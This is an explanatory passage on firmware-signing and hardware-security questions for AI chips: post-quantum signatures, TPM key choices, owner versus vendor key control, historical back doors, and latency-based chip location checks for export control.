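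A designer can require two signatures of different types in case one type is broken. CHIPS Alliance documents that Caliptra's fuses hold one hash covering both an elliptic-curve (P-384) key and either an LMS or an ML-DSA key. Firmware needs a valid signature from each key. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone breaks P-384 during a server's life and a 5% chance that someone breaks ML-DSA. If the two events are independent, the chance that both are broken is 1%. Double signing doesn't protect against a flaw in the signature-checking code that bypasses both checks.

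### Chips already in service

Read-only code can't be updated to support a new signature scheme. The firmware it starts can check stronger signatures on all later software, but an attacker who forges the signature on that firmware can substitute a version without those checks. Some chips have a second scheme that their makers left switched off, and burning a fuse may turn it on. Other chips need to be replaced or guarded. Matishak and Martin quote the NSA's warning that buying hardware without quantum-resistant protection could "require costly hardware replacement" later. A US executive order from June 2026 sets a deadline of 2031 for post-quantum signatures on the government's most important systems. A server that enters service in 2026 and runs for five years would still have its original chips in 2031.

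An attacker who forges a firmware signature still has to install the firmware, which usually takes administrator rights or physical access. Measured boot would also reveal the forged firmware to the key service in the running example. But if the attestation key uses the same weak signature scheme, the attacker can forge the attestation report as well.

According to Garrett, most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2048-bit RSA. He estimates that physically extracting a key from a TPM costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a weak key in a TPM is still safer than a strong key on a disk. Switching the TPM to RSA makes signing much slower. The delay hardly matters for a key service that receives one request each time a server starts, so RSA seems the better choice there until new hardware arrives.

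### Who holds the keys?

Strong signatures protect whoever controls the signing key, who may not be the machine's buyer. Manufacturers have good reasons to keep control. They can guard one key carefully and send fixes to millions of machines, while many owners would lose a key or store it insecurely on a laptop.

An owner who has no key for signing firmware depends on the manufacturer for as long as the machine lasts. When Intel stopped supporting the server product with the lighttpd flaw, an owner with a signing key could have tried to repair it. Owner control also lets a cloud company refuse an update it distrusts. Caliptra requires signatures from both the vendor and the owner, so a thief would need both keys to install malicious firmware, but either party can block an update. CHIPS Alliance lists transfer of ownership among Caliptra 2.1's features, which matters when a data centre sells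 its old servers.

Full owner control is a problem for AI governance because nobody else can rely on the chip to verify that its owner is keeping a promise, such as a limit on training. Petrie and colleagues propose a guarantee processor that several governments could control jointly, which would avoid this problem.

State involvement raises the fear of back doors, and history justifies it. In 1993 the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let officials obtain the key. A year later the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could get round the officials' access, because the check protecting it was only 16 bits long. A back door built for one government can also be taken over by someone else. In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed that intruders had altered its firewalls, which used a random number generator that many experts believed the NSA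 had designed with a back door. The intruders had replaced a number in the generator so that they could use the back door themselves.

Remote shut-off raises similar worries. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including tracking and remote shut-off. NVIDIA replied that its chips have no back doors or kill switches and argued that adding them would help hackers. NVIDIA had an obvious commercial interest, but its technical argument is sound, because one stolen shut-off key could stop many data centres at once.

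US proposals have focused on finding smuggled chips. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to add location checks to the most advanced AI chips within 180 days of the Act becoming law, and to report chips found somewhere other than their authorised location. In July 2025, the government's AI Action Plan recommended exploring such checks. In December 2025, NVIDIA confirmed that it had built optional software that can estimate where a customer's chips are.

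A trusted computer can check a chip's location without satellite navigation. It sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it, and the computer times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The check shows roughly where a chip is without giving anyone the power to turn it off. Petrie and colleagues also describe a stricter version in which the chip stops working if it can't show that it is near an approved computer, which would bring back the worry about remote shut-off.

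Both versions depend on the chip keeping its private key secret. A smuggler who extracts the key can put it on an ordinary computer near the trusted one and have that computer answer in place of the chip, which can then run on another continent. TEE.fail extracted such keys from Intel processors for far less than the price of an AI chip.
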